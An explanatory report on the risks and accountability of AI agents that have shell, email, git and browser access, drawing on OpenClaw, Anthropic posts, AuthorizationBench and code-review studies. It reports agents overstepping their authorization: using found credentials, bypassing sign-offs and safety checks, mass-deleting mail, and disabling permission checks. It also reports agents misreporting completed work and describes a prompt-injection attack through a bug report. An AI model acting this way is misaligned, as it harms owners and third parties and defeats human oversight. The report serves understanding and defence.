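# AI agents with shell, email, git and browser access: what they can do and who answers for it

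## How an AI agent acts on a computer, and what accountability means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let its output change things on a computer. Agents now run commands in a shell (the text interface for controlling an operating system), send email, change and merge code in git (the version-tracking system most programmers use), and operate a browser already logged in to a person's accounts. They do this for the person or organisation that deploys them, sometimes while that person is away. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a public index of 67 agents, 75 percent of which specialised either in using computers for varied tasks or in software engineering. The access this work requires also lets an agent delete files, leak messages or take down a service, and it is often unclear afterwards who must answer for the harm.

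### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a January 2026 account of the company's coding agent, describes one cycle as central to every AI agent. A language model takes in text and produces text, and it relies on the software around it, usually called the harness, to open a file or reach a mail server. The harness gives the model its context (all the text the model reads before it produces anything), carries out actions and enforces permissions. Anthropic makes this distinction in its own coding product, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex harness does not depend on one particular model.

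Suppose a developer types "find the failing test and email the team". (A test is a small program that checks whether part of the code still works.) The harness first assembles the context: the request, any standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of the available tools. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* points out, the model has no access to its history or capabilities unless the harness includes them in the context. The model then produces either ordinary text or a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names one tool and its parameters. Here the first tool call would name the shell and contain the command that runs the tests. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness picks up the request, checks it and starts the command.

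The command prints that one test out of two hundred failed, and the harness adds that output to the context. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a second tool call, to read the file with the failing test. The harness adds the file's contents to the context too. A third call names the email tool and gives recipients, a subject and a body. The harness sends the message to the mail server and adds the server's confirmation to the context. On the last pass the model produces only text, such as "The date test fails, and the team has the details," and the loop ends because there is no tool call to run.

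Three features of this small task matter a good deal in larger ones. The developer never said who "the team" was, so the agent took the recipients from whatever was in its context, perhaps an old thread or a contact list. Each step also built on text that an earlier step brought in, whoever wrote it. And the agent generated its closing sentence like the rest of its text, without checking the mail server, so that sentence can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had shell and email access. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report.

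The harness is the last place to stop an action before it happens. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, the harness validates the parameters of each tool call before running it, and an added program can block the call at that point, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. The same documentation lists a default time limit of 48 hours for each attempt by a model, so one message from a person can set off a very long chain of tool calls.

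### Borrowed credentials

The mail server in the example accepted the message because the harness presented the developer's password, or a token that stands in for it. Most of an agent's power comes from credentials like these. A code-hosting site accepts a change because it comes with the developer's key, and a shop takes an order because the browser already holds the customer's login. These systems check the credential but cannot check whether a person or an agent made the request, because the request looks the same in both cases.

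Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, reports that requests to the company's servers from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, look the same as requests from any other client program. According to the post, an attacker who steers an agent into sending data out leaves a log entry for a successful, authorized request. Krebs on Security (2026) reported a similar warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security professionally. Some owners had left the control page of their OpenClaw installation open to the internet. Anyone who found it could read every credential the agent used, and could then take data out through the agent's existing connections in a way that looked like normal traffic.

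An agent usually borrows its user's access, but there are other arrangements. Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to set up their own email accounts. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's protected store, and the agent's isolated environment gets a token with narrower rights. The token lasts for one session and can be revoked without locking out the user. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

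### How OpenClaw is built

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, at first under another name. It is a harness for a personal assistant. The user installs it on a computer, chooses a language model from one of several companies, and talks to the agent through an ordinary chat app. Its central program, the gateway, runs continuously and connects the model to messaging channels, stored memory, tools and a scheduler.

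The channels include Discord, Signal, Teams and WhatsApp. They can let more people give the agent input than a terminal does, where only the person at the keyboard can type. A chat channel may have many members, and anyone can write to an email address.

The agent's memory is a folder of text files, because a language model retains nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, which holds the default operating instructions, includes the lines "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity." Other files hold the agent's persona and boundaries, facts about the user, long-term memories and daily logs. The harness loads most of the files into the context when a session starts, although OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* advises loading the long-term memory file only in private sessions, never in group chats.

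The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions, as Shapira and colleagues describe. This makes it convenient for an owner to change the agent's habits by talking to it. But the rules in the file may also change after the owner writes them, and anyone who gets the agent to make one edit influences every later session that loads the file.

OpenClaw also starts work on a schedule. In February 2026 the gateway triggered a "heartbeat" every thirty minutes, which ran the model on a checklist and let it act on anything that needed attention. The developers have since retired heartbeats. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation now gets an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which runs every thirty minutes by default and can be edited or deleted by the owner. So the agent may send an email at four in the morning even if nobody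 wrote to it that night.

It is less certain how much initiative agents take with this setup. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, they took very little. People started most of the actions, and the agents tended to go back to asking for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to work alone. The scheduler was faulty for part of the two weeks, but the pattern continued after it was repaired. The trial used Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026. Stronger models have since replaced them, so the finding is weak evidence about agents installed today.

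### Access and authorization

An agent's access, meaning what its credentials and harness technically permit, can exceed its authorization, meaning what the person who deployed it has allowed. The developer who asked for the failing test authorized some reading, a test run and one email, but the same credentials would probably have permitted deleting the project and writing to every customer. Nothing in the loop itself limits the agent to what was authorized.

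OpenClaw gives its agent a folder to work in, but its *Agent workspace* page warns that the folder is only a starting point and "not a hard sandbox" (a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). Unless someone turns sandboxing on, the agent's tools can reach files elsewhere on the machine. Shapira and colleagues note that an installation on a personal computer has access by default to all local files, credentials and services, so they put each of their agents on a separate virtual machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* adds that commands on the host computer run without an approval prompt by default, and calls this an intentional choice for a single trusted operator.

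An owner can write restrictions into an agent's instruction files, but these affect only what the model tends to do, not what it can access. According to OpenClaw, the tools section of its instruction file does not control which tools are available. Krebs on Security reports that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction limited what the agent was authorized to do, but it still had the access it needed to delete messages.

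### Owner, non-owner, provider and third party

Shapira and colleagues give names to most of the parties. The owner is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, controls the environment it runs in and can change or revoke its permissions. The provider is the company that supplies the language model. Both shape the agent's behaviour, the provider through training and the owner through instruction files, tool permissions and settings. A non-owner is anyone else who can send the agent messages or put text where it will read it. Putting text where the agent will read it makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in an email or a web page.

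Affected third parties may never interact with the agent, such as customers whose addresses were in the failing test's log if the agent attached that log to its email. The people who wrote the harness also matter, since they chose its defaults.

A human assistant normally knows which of these people is the boss, but an agent has that knowledge only as more text in its context. OpenClaw's instructions declare who the owner is, but Shapira and colleagues argue that the model cannot verify this, and a display name in a chat is not proof of authority. In their trial, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was writing most urgently, most recently or most coercively. The OpenClaw project plans around this. Its *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority the owner delegated to it, and describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and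 the bot did what they asked." On that view, a non-owner in the agent's chat channel has, in practice, the owner's access without the owner's authorization.

### Three questions of accountability

Accountability for an agent with this kind of access means answering three questions. Did the owner authorize the action? Can someone trace it to the agent that acted and the person it acted for? Who must explain what happened and repair the harm?

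In the earlier example of the email with the customers' addresses, the developer authorized an email about the failing test and did not mention attachments. People could disagree about whether that covers sending the log, because it depends on what the developer meant, which nobody can establish from the files on the computer.

The agent's actions are harder to trace because it uses the developer's credentials. The mail server's records show a message from the developer's account, and only the harness has a record of the tool call that sent it. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session and an audit ledger. The ledger records that a tool ran, in which run, and with what result, but not the parameters or the content. Someone with only the ledger could establish that the agent had used the email tool but could not find the addresses in the attachment. Kolt counts attributing specific actions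 to particular agents among the core functions of any infrastructure for governing agents, and suggests verifying that an agent acts on behalf of a particular person or organisation.

The hardest question is who answers for what an agent does. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that wiped out its email setup, without its owner's knowledge or consent, because a non-owner wanted a secret kept and asked it to. They list five parties who might be to blame: the non-owner who asked, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the framework developers who allowed unrestricted shell access, and the provider whose training produced a model that could go along with the request. They do not choose among the five, but they define responsibility as the accountability of people and institutions, so the agent is not the one expected to explain or repair what happened. Kolt asks whether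 an agent's actions bind its user under contract law, and how tort law would divide liability for harm among users, developers and intermediaries.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that under current designs, responsibility can be neither clearly assigned nor enforced. They base this on eleven case studies in a laboratory where the agents had unrestricted shell access and the researchers were trying to make them fail. The studies are good evidence that such problems can occur, but they don't measure how often.

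### Usefulness and blast radius

An owner could avoid most of this by giving the agent very little access, but the agent would then do very little work. Krebs on Security observes that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. Companies face the same tradeoff. Anthropic's May 2026 post says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By the time of the post, that level of access was routine, and the company's developers were more productive as a result.

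Anthropic splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The company reports that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the blast radius keeps growing as capabilities and access expand. The expected loss can therefore rise even as failures become rarer. For example, an agent might fail once in a hundred tasks and destroy an afternoon's work each time. If its successor fails once in a thousand tasks, but each failure causes an outage that wastes a hundred afternoons, the expected loss per task is ten times higher. The owner also sees fewer failures, and so has less reason to keep watching.

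Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that the balance now "tips heavily toward adoption", though the post attaches the condition that the products can be made safe. In April 2026 the company also judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release. Owners weigh the same benefits and risks on a smaller scale each time they connect a service. Shapira and colleagues mention the option of granting an agent read-only access to a calendar, which prevents it from deleting meetings but also from moving them.

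## What shell, email, git and browser access each make possible

Some services expose an agent's owner to more risk than others. NIST, the US standards agency, helped host a workshop where about 140 experts discussed how to classify the tools that agents use. Participants suggested sorting tools by what they can reach, whether they can write as well as read, how severe the possible harm is and whether that harm can be reversed. For accountability, it also matters who besides the owner is affected by an action and what trace the action leaves.

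### Shell

An agent with a shell can run any program and open any file that its user could. On a personal computer, that usually gives it access to credentials for other systems, because programming tools tend to keep them in ordinary files or environment variables (named values the operating system passes to the programs it starts). Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that desktop systems have no good way to grant access to everything except a password manager, a bank and a file of cloud keys. Separate user accounts would provide a boundary, but in practice people do all their work in one account.

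These credentials extend the shell's reach to other machines. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions SSH keys, which open connections to remote computers, among the files an agent could leak if its network access is unrestricted. An agent can also damage remote systems without leaking anything. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster of servers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automated check stopped it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

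Many harnesses let the owner allow certain commands in advance, so that the agent doesn't have to ask each time. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with "python". Developers who work in Python need such commands to run their tests, but Python carries out whatever instructions a script contains. The agent can write a short script that deletes a folder, sends a key to a remote server or starts any other program on the machine. The rule doesn't prevent this because it checks only how the command begins. Anthropic therefore treats such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command, although about 43 percent of active users of the command-line version have written one. Narrowing the rule to a single named script helps only if the agent can't edit that script.

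Shell commands have no general undo. Claude Code can rewind the changes it makes with its own file editor, but Anthropic's documentation warns that this doesn't restore files changed by shell commands. The usual Unix command for deleting files also bypasses the trash folder, so recovering them depends on having a backup.

An agent's actions may also leave little trace. A typical desktop computer does not log every file that a program reads or changes, so the harness's transcript is the best record of what happened. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, which limited how far back Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, could follow the work of coding agents at a London startup. An agent with full shell access could also alter or delete transcripts stored on the same machine.

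### Email

A mailbox may hold years of private records, such as contracts and medical letters, much of it about people other than the owner. It also receives the codes other services use to confirm a person's identity. According to O'Reilly, the security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, an attacker who took over an OpenClaw agent could extract months of private messages and attachments, impersonate the owner to contacts, and insert messages into existing conversations. An agent has the same access when it makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

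Deleting mail is often less serious than sending it. Most mail services keep deleted messages for some time, so an owner may recover from a mass deletion like the one Summer Yue ran to stop, unless the agent has also emptied the trash. Some services delay outgoing mail for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it, but once the recipient's server has accepted a message, the owner can only send a correction. By then the recipient will have read the message as the owner's words and may have acted on it.

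Email access alone can give an agent private data, text from strangers (since anyone can write to an email address) and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls these three conditions the "lethal trifecta" for data theft.

Email leaves a durable trace because the agent cannot delete the recipient's copy, but that copy shows only the owner as the sender.

### Git

Git stores a project as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes linked to the one before. A team usually keeps the shared copy, called a repository, on a site such as GitHub. A developer makes changes on a branch, a separate line of commits, and then opens a pull request, which proposes merging them into the main branch. Others can review the changes before the merge.

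An agent with a developer's git credentials can read and change whatever that developer can. If the developer is an administrator, this may include the rules that protect the main branch. At the startup in Manji's study, the agents shared a login that could open, approve and merge pull requests and turn off branch protection, and agents turned it off for some individual merges. An agent can also be given narrower access. Anthropic says the web version of Claude Code keeps git credentials outside the agent's sandbox and checks that the agent pushes only to the configured branch.

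Git makes most mistakes easy to undo. It keeps earlier commits, so a new commit can reverse a bad one. But this protects only committed work, and `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes. A force push can replace the shared history with the agent's version, and colleagues' commits may then survive only in older copies on their own machines.

Publishing a secret is worse, because if an agent pushes a password to a public repository and removes it a minute later, the owner still has to assume someone copied it and replace the password everywhere. The same command that routinely sends code to the team's private repository would leak that code if the destination were public, so Anthropic's automated check looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs.

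Merged code may also start running immediately. At Manji's startup, a push to the production branch deploys automatically, so customers begin using the new code without any further decision. Reverting a faulty commit restores the old code but does not repair customer records that the faulty version changed.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Public repositories record pull requests and reviews, so researchers can measure how often anyone checks an agent's work before it enters a project. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 71.5 percent were merged, 21.6 percent were closed without being merged and 6.9 percent remained open. The merge rate ranged from 43 percent for GitHub's Copilot to 83 percent for OpenAI's Codex, and the median time to a decision on a Codex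 pull request was under an hour. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that 82.8 percent of people's closed pull requests had been merged, compared with 76.8 percent of agents'.

The sample covers December 2024 to July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), so the agents were much weaker than current ones. It is also small compared with the 2.83 million agent-written pull requests that *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified on GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026.

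*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 33,596 pull requests and found no recorded review for 61.4 percent. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.8 percent had reviews only from AI tools, 10.1 percent only from people, and 31.1 percent from both. So a person left a review on about 16 percent of all the agents' pull requests, counting remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me) and instructions telling an agent what to fix.

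In repositories where Duma and colleagues had pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed about 30 percent of the agent-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones. The low overall rate of human review therefore seems to depend more on the repository than on whether an agent wrote the code. But among reviewed pull requests in these repositories, people were the only reviewers for 25 percent of the human-written ones and 8 percent of the agent-written ones.

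Almost all the merges went through human accounts. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, followed 29,585 pull requests from the same dataset and found that automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, 0.24 percent of all merges. In 33 of those cases, a person had completed a review before the automated account merged. This is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because an agent can also merge through a developer's login. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that only Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the logins of the developers who use them. Chung and Hassan also note that, for automated merges, the logs record who executed the merge but not who decided on it.

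Manji could measure part of this gap by comparing GitHub's records with the agents' transcripts. During two weeks in October 2026, the startup required every merge into its main branch to have an approval from someone other than the author. All 263 merges by people's accounts met the rule, but for 71 of them (27 percent), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji. The agent was passing on Manji's decision in some cases and had made the decision itself in others, but nobody recorded which. The figure comes from one small company, so it is weak evidence about other teams, but any team whose agents share people's accounts could have the same problem.

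*Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports that GitHub's own cloud agent cannot approve or merge a pull request it wrote. But Manji notes that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires.

More recent figures conflict on whether human review is declining. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests in public repositories with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human authors. But for 40 percent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had launched the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

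*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a decline in human review at one mid-sized software company. By April 2026, about 90 percent of the company's pull requests carried an AI label. The share with at least one human review had fallen from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review had risen from about 19 to 84 percent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet.

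Volume probably explains some of the decline. Pull requests at that company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI repositories. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but it fell below 30 percent for accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests. In a fixed group of active repositories, the rate for those accounts was about 40 percent.

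### Browser

An agent that operates the owner's browser can use every site where the owner is logged in, perhaps including a bank, a payroll system and the settings pages of other services. The browser gives each site its own cookies (small pieces of data that can prove a login) and prevents other sites from reading them. Alpert considers this one of the few working forms of isolation on a personal computer, but it doesn't stop an agent from moving between sites as a person does.

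Web pages are designed for people, and websites often have no way to give an agent partial permissions. A program that connects to a calendar through a programming interface can sometimes get a token that only lets it read events, but a browser login usually lets an agent do everything the account holder can. The harness can't easily add the missing limits, because browser tool calls are so general. When the testing company Trajectory Labs evaluated agents for Anthropic, it gave them browser tools that did little more than pass on basic functions such as opening an address. A click on the same spot may enlarge a photograph on one page and confirm a payment on another, so a rule about clicks can't be used to separate the two without examining the page.

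In September 2025, Alpert hoped for a browser that would let users choose which sites an agent may visit and would enforce those choices. Such a browser could block an agent from a bank's website, but an agent allowed onto the site to check a balance might still be able to make a transfer.

Whether the owner can undo an action depends on the site. A shop may cancel an order an hour later, while a bank may be unable to recover a payment. The owner can delete a public post, but not the copies readers have made. The site's logs may be detailed, but they record the action under the owner's login. The browser history lists the pages visited, but usually not what the agent typed into them.

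### Combined access

In a reply to a US government request for information, Anthropic lists browsing agents, coding agents and assistants connected to outside services as different kinds of systems. An agent with shell, email, git and browser access combines all three.

Suppose each tool can both bring information in and send it out. A single agent with shell, email, git and browser access then has sixteen routes for information, because whatever it reads through one tool can leave through any of the four. Four agents with one tool each would have only four routes between them, such as from one email to another. Giving the single agent a fifth tool would add nine routes, for a total of twenty-five. The routes are not equally dangerous, and the count doesn't measure how likely an agent is to use them. But a review of each tool separately would miss twelve of the sixteen, including the one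 from a private file on the computer to a public web page.

Combining tools also makes access harder to revoke. An owner may disable the email tool and forget that the browser is logged in to webmail, or block pushes from the shell while the agent can still edit the same files on GitHub's website. On an ordinary laptop, shell access alone gives an agent nearly everything the other three tools do, since git runs from the shell and a script can send email or control a browser.

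Attackers have already used a chain of this kind. According to Krebs on Security, the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, set up an agent to sort bug reports and let any GitHub user start it by filing one. In January 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a certain package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

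### One bug report through all four tools

The effects of combining these kinds of access also compound when nobody is attacking. Suppose a customer emails a small company to say that its invoices show the wrong month, and the owner tells an agent to fix the problem and announce the fix. Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk that when the US government asked for information on agent security, it limited the request to agents that can create "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". A similar distinction applies here between changes on the owner's machine and changes outside it.

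The agent first reads the email. It may misunderstand the complaint, for example by blaming the date format when the real cause is a time zone, but the mistake affects nobody else as long as the agent doesn't reply. Next it uses the shell to find the code, edit it and run the tests. It could overwrite a file and lose the owner an afternoon's work, but the damage would normally stay on the machine. However, if the project's settings connect the tests to the live database, a test run could change customers' records, even though running tests looks like an entirely local step.

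The agent then commits the change on the owner's computer and pushes it to the shared repository. If nothing has escaped earlier, the owner can undo any error before the push by discarding the local changes. After the push, everyone with access to the repository can copy whatever the agent included, such as a debugging file that contains the customer's email. If the code is also faulty, colleagues build on it after the merge, and customers start receiving invoices with a different mistake in them if the company deploys automatically.

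Finally, the agent uses the browser to post on the company's website that the invoice dates have been corrected, and it thanks the customer by name. The statement is false, and the customer never agreed to be named. One misreading has led to faulty code, wrong invoices and a false public claim in the company's name. Reverting the merge fixes only the code. Someone still has to reissue the invoices, correct the announcement and apologise to the customer.

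### The four kinds of access compared

| Access | What the agent can reach | Can the owner undo it? | Who else it affects | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Any program or file open to the user, including stored credentials | Often only from a backup | Users of any system the credentials open | Mainly the harness's transcript, while it lasts |
| Email | Private records, and sending in the owner's name | Deleted mail often; sent mail no | Recipients and people named in messages | Recipients' copies, under the owner's name |
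| Git | Every repository open to the account, sometimes its protection rules | Most commits; not leaked secrets, and not always lost history or the effects of deployed code | Colleagues and users of the software | Detailed history of accounts, but not of who decided |
| Browser | Every site where the owner is logged in | Depends on the site | Anyone who deals with the owner there, or reads what the agent posts | Site logs and browser history, under the owner's login |

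## Agents that do more than they were asked

Overreach is an action that the owner did not authorize and no attacker prompted. The agent has often understood its goal correctly but uses its access to pursue it in a way the owner would have refused, such as deleting a colleague's branch while tidying a repository.

### How an obstacle leads to overreach

Suppose an owner tells an agent to get the test version of a website working again. Like most requests to agents, this one names a result and leaves the method open. When the agent tries to deploy the site, the server rejects its login. The agent can't tell from the "access denied" message whether someone restricted access on purpose or a password has merely expired. A careful employee would ask, but the agent may instead search the computer for another key. If it finds one that works, it may carry on as though it had permission, even though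 the owner never agreed to this use of the key.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples, adapted from the company's internal incident log. After a login error, one agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Another retried a deployment with an option that skips the safety check it had just failed. A third, asked to "clean up old branches", used a pattern to select branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Unlike the first two, the third agent had not hit an obstacle, and it overreached because the request was vague and its access was broad.

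Sometimes the agent doesn't have to look for a credential. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

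Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and distinguishes it from an honest mistake about what a command will affect, such as taking a shared database for a test copy or someone else's branch for the agent's own. Clearer labels and better documentation would prevent many such mistakes, but they would do little to stop an agent from using a key it knows belongs to another job. A log may not show whether the agent was overeager or mistaken, because the command looks the same either way. Some cases also fall between the two. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent at Anthropic guessed that this meant the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, which exceeded the request only if the guess was wrong.

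Agents do not always overstep out of ignorance. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The company's analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

### AuthorizationBench

Most safety tests for agents score the resulting harm, so an agent that deletes emails without permission can pass if the emails were junk. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead scores whether the agent acted without permission. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, appeared in October 2026.

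Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts, (I, C, O). The instruction I is the owner's request in ordinary language. The completion criteria C define success, and the agent completes the task if it satisfies at least one of them. The out-of-authorization actions O are specific acts that the request did not cover, and the agent oversteps if it performs at least one of them. Completion and overstepping are judged independently. In one task, the owner asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix but also uses the owner's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, so it has both completed the task and overstepped.

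The contracts come from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Zhang and colleagues found these cases in social media posts, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task that an agent could run, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the harmfulness of the forbidden action or the pressure on the agent. The resulting 286 tasks cover ten domains, including office work, finance and healthcare.

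The pressures fall into 14 types. Twelve are ordinary, such as an ambiguous phrase, an expired instruction from an earlier session, or a permitted route that takes more steps than the forbidden one. The two malicious types are a planted command and a forged document that misstates what the owner has allowed. The simulated computer never blocks the forbidden action, and there is always a permitted way to finish the task. Another model plays the owner. It replies only when the agent contacts it, accepts proposals within the request and refuses the rest.

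Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model works through a problem before it acts) in three harnesses, giving 24 configurations. Each attempted all 286 tasks once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results and agreed with a human annotator about overstepping in 97 of 100 sampled runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

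Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of runs. The lowest and highest rates, 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both came from OpenAI's harness at high effort. The rate also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in about 14 percent of runs in two of the harnesses and 18.9 percent in Anthropic's.

Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed the task, 19.1 percent included a forbidden action. Configurations that completed more tasks took forbidden actions neither more nor less often. An agent could also take a forbidden action and still fail the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps without an answer.

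| What differed | Share of runs that overstepped | Share of runs that overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Source of pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | Malicious: 17.6% | Ordinary: 23.5% |
| Effect of the forbidden action (91 matched pairs) | Direct harm: 17.9% | No direct harm: 20.8% |
| Question to the owner before finishing | Asked: 14.0% | Did not ask: 21.6% |

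The overall rates for low and high effort were nearly identical, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent. An owner therefore can't count on a higher effort setting to keep an agent within its instructions.

The experiment found a statistically significant difference between ordinary and malicious pressure, but not between harmful and harmless actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of a request. That would fit both results, since a planted command looks suspicious, unlike a convenient shortcut. However, the experiment did not test how training produced the models' behaviour.

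### What the 19.2 percent measures

The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that people should expect overstepping in about one of every five tasks they delegate, at least for everyday use. Every task contains a temptation by design, and the whole set was developed from 44 cases in which an agent had already gone too far. Most ordinary requests probably offer less opportunity to overstep. The figure also combines overstepping with and without an attacker, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious material. The 23.5 percent rate from the ordinary half of the matched pairs is a closer measure of overreach in the strict sense, with no attacker, though it too applies only to tasks with a built-in temptation.

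Other features of the benchmark lower the figure. The judge checked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so an agent could overstep in an unlisted way and still pass. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, which excludes failures that develop over hours of work.

Overstepping also seems to cluster in particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 percent of these 720 combinations. If overstepping occurred at random in 19.2 percent of runs, it would appear in about 47 percent of the combinations. Assuming the 30 tasks resemble the rest, an agent that oversteps once on a task is likely to do so again on the same task.

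The rate measured in actual use is far lower. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which the benchmark did not test, and caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These behaviours together occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, but a completion is a single model output, and a long task can contain hundreds. The count also covers a narrower set of behaviours than the benchmark does, and includes only the cases that the monitoring caught. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent oversteps.

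The finding that agents overstepped less often when they consulted the owner looks the most useful in practice, but it is a correlation. Agents asked a question before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and 21.6 percent of the rest. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and domain, the odds of overstepping were still about 40 percent lower when the agent had asked. However, tasks that prompt a question may differ from tasks that don't. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3 percent, yet their overall rates of overstepping were close, at about 18 and 20 percent.

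Another reason for caution is that the agent often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which it both overstepped and asked the owner something, it asked only after the first forbidden action. The simulated owner was also more reliable than most real ones. It was always reachable and had instructions to refuse every forbidden action, whereas real owners sleep and are prone to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many prompts.

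### What users report

User complaints add evidence from tasks that nobody designed to go wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent handled a task differently from what the user expected, and excluded general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough. A language model sorted the posts and identified 4,367 that described at least one such failure, for a total of 6,623 failures. Their classification of the failures, published in October 2026, has 23 categories in seven groups.

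| Group | Instances | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 1,921 (29.0%) | Running on without progress 1,017; using excessive resources 603; stopping too early 301 |
| Adherence | 1,778 (26.8%) | Ignoring an explicit instruction 863; departing from the expected course 763; making an unexpected plan 117; failing to adapt to changes 35 |
| Misrepresentation | 1,148 (17.3%) | Of its own actions 679; of the state of its environment 213; of its tools 204; of its sources 52 |
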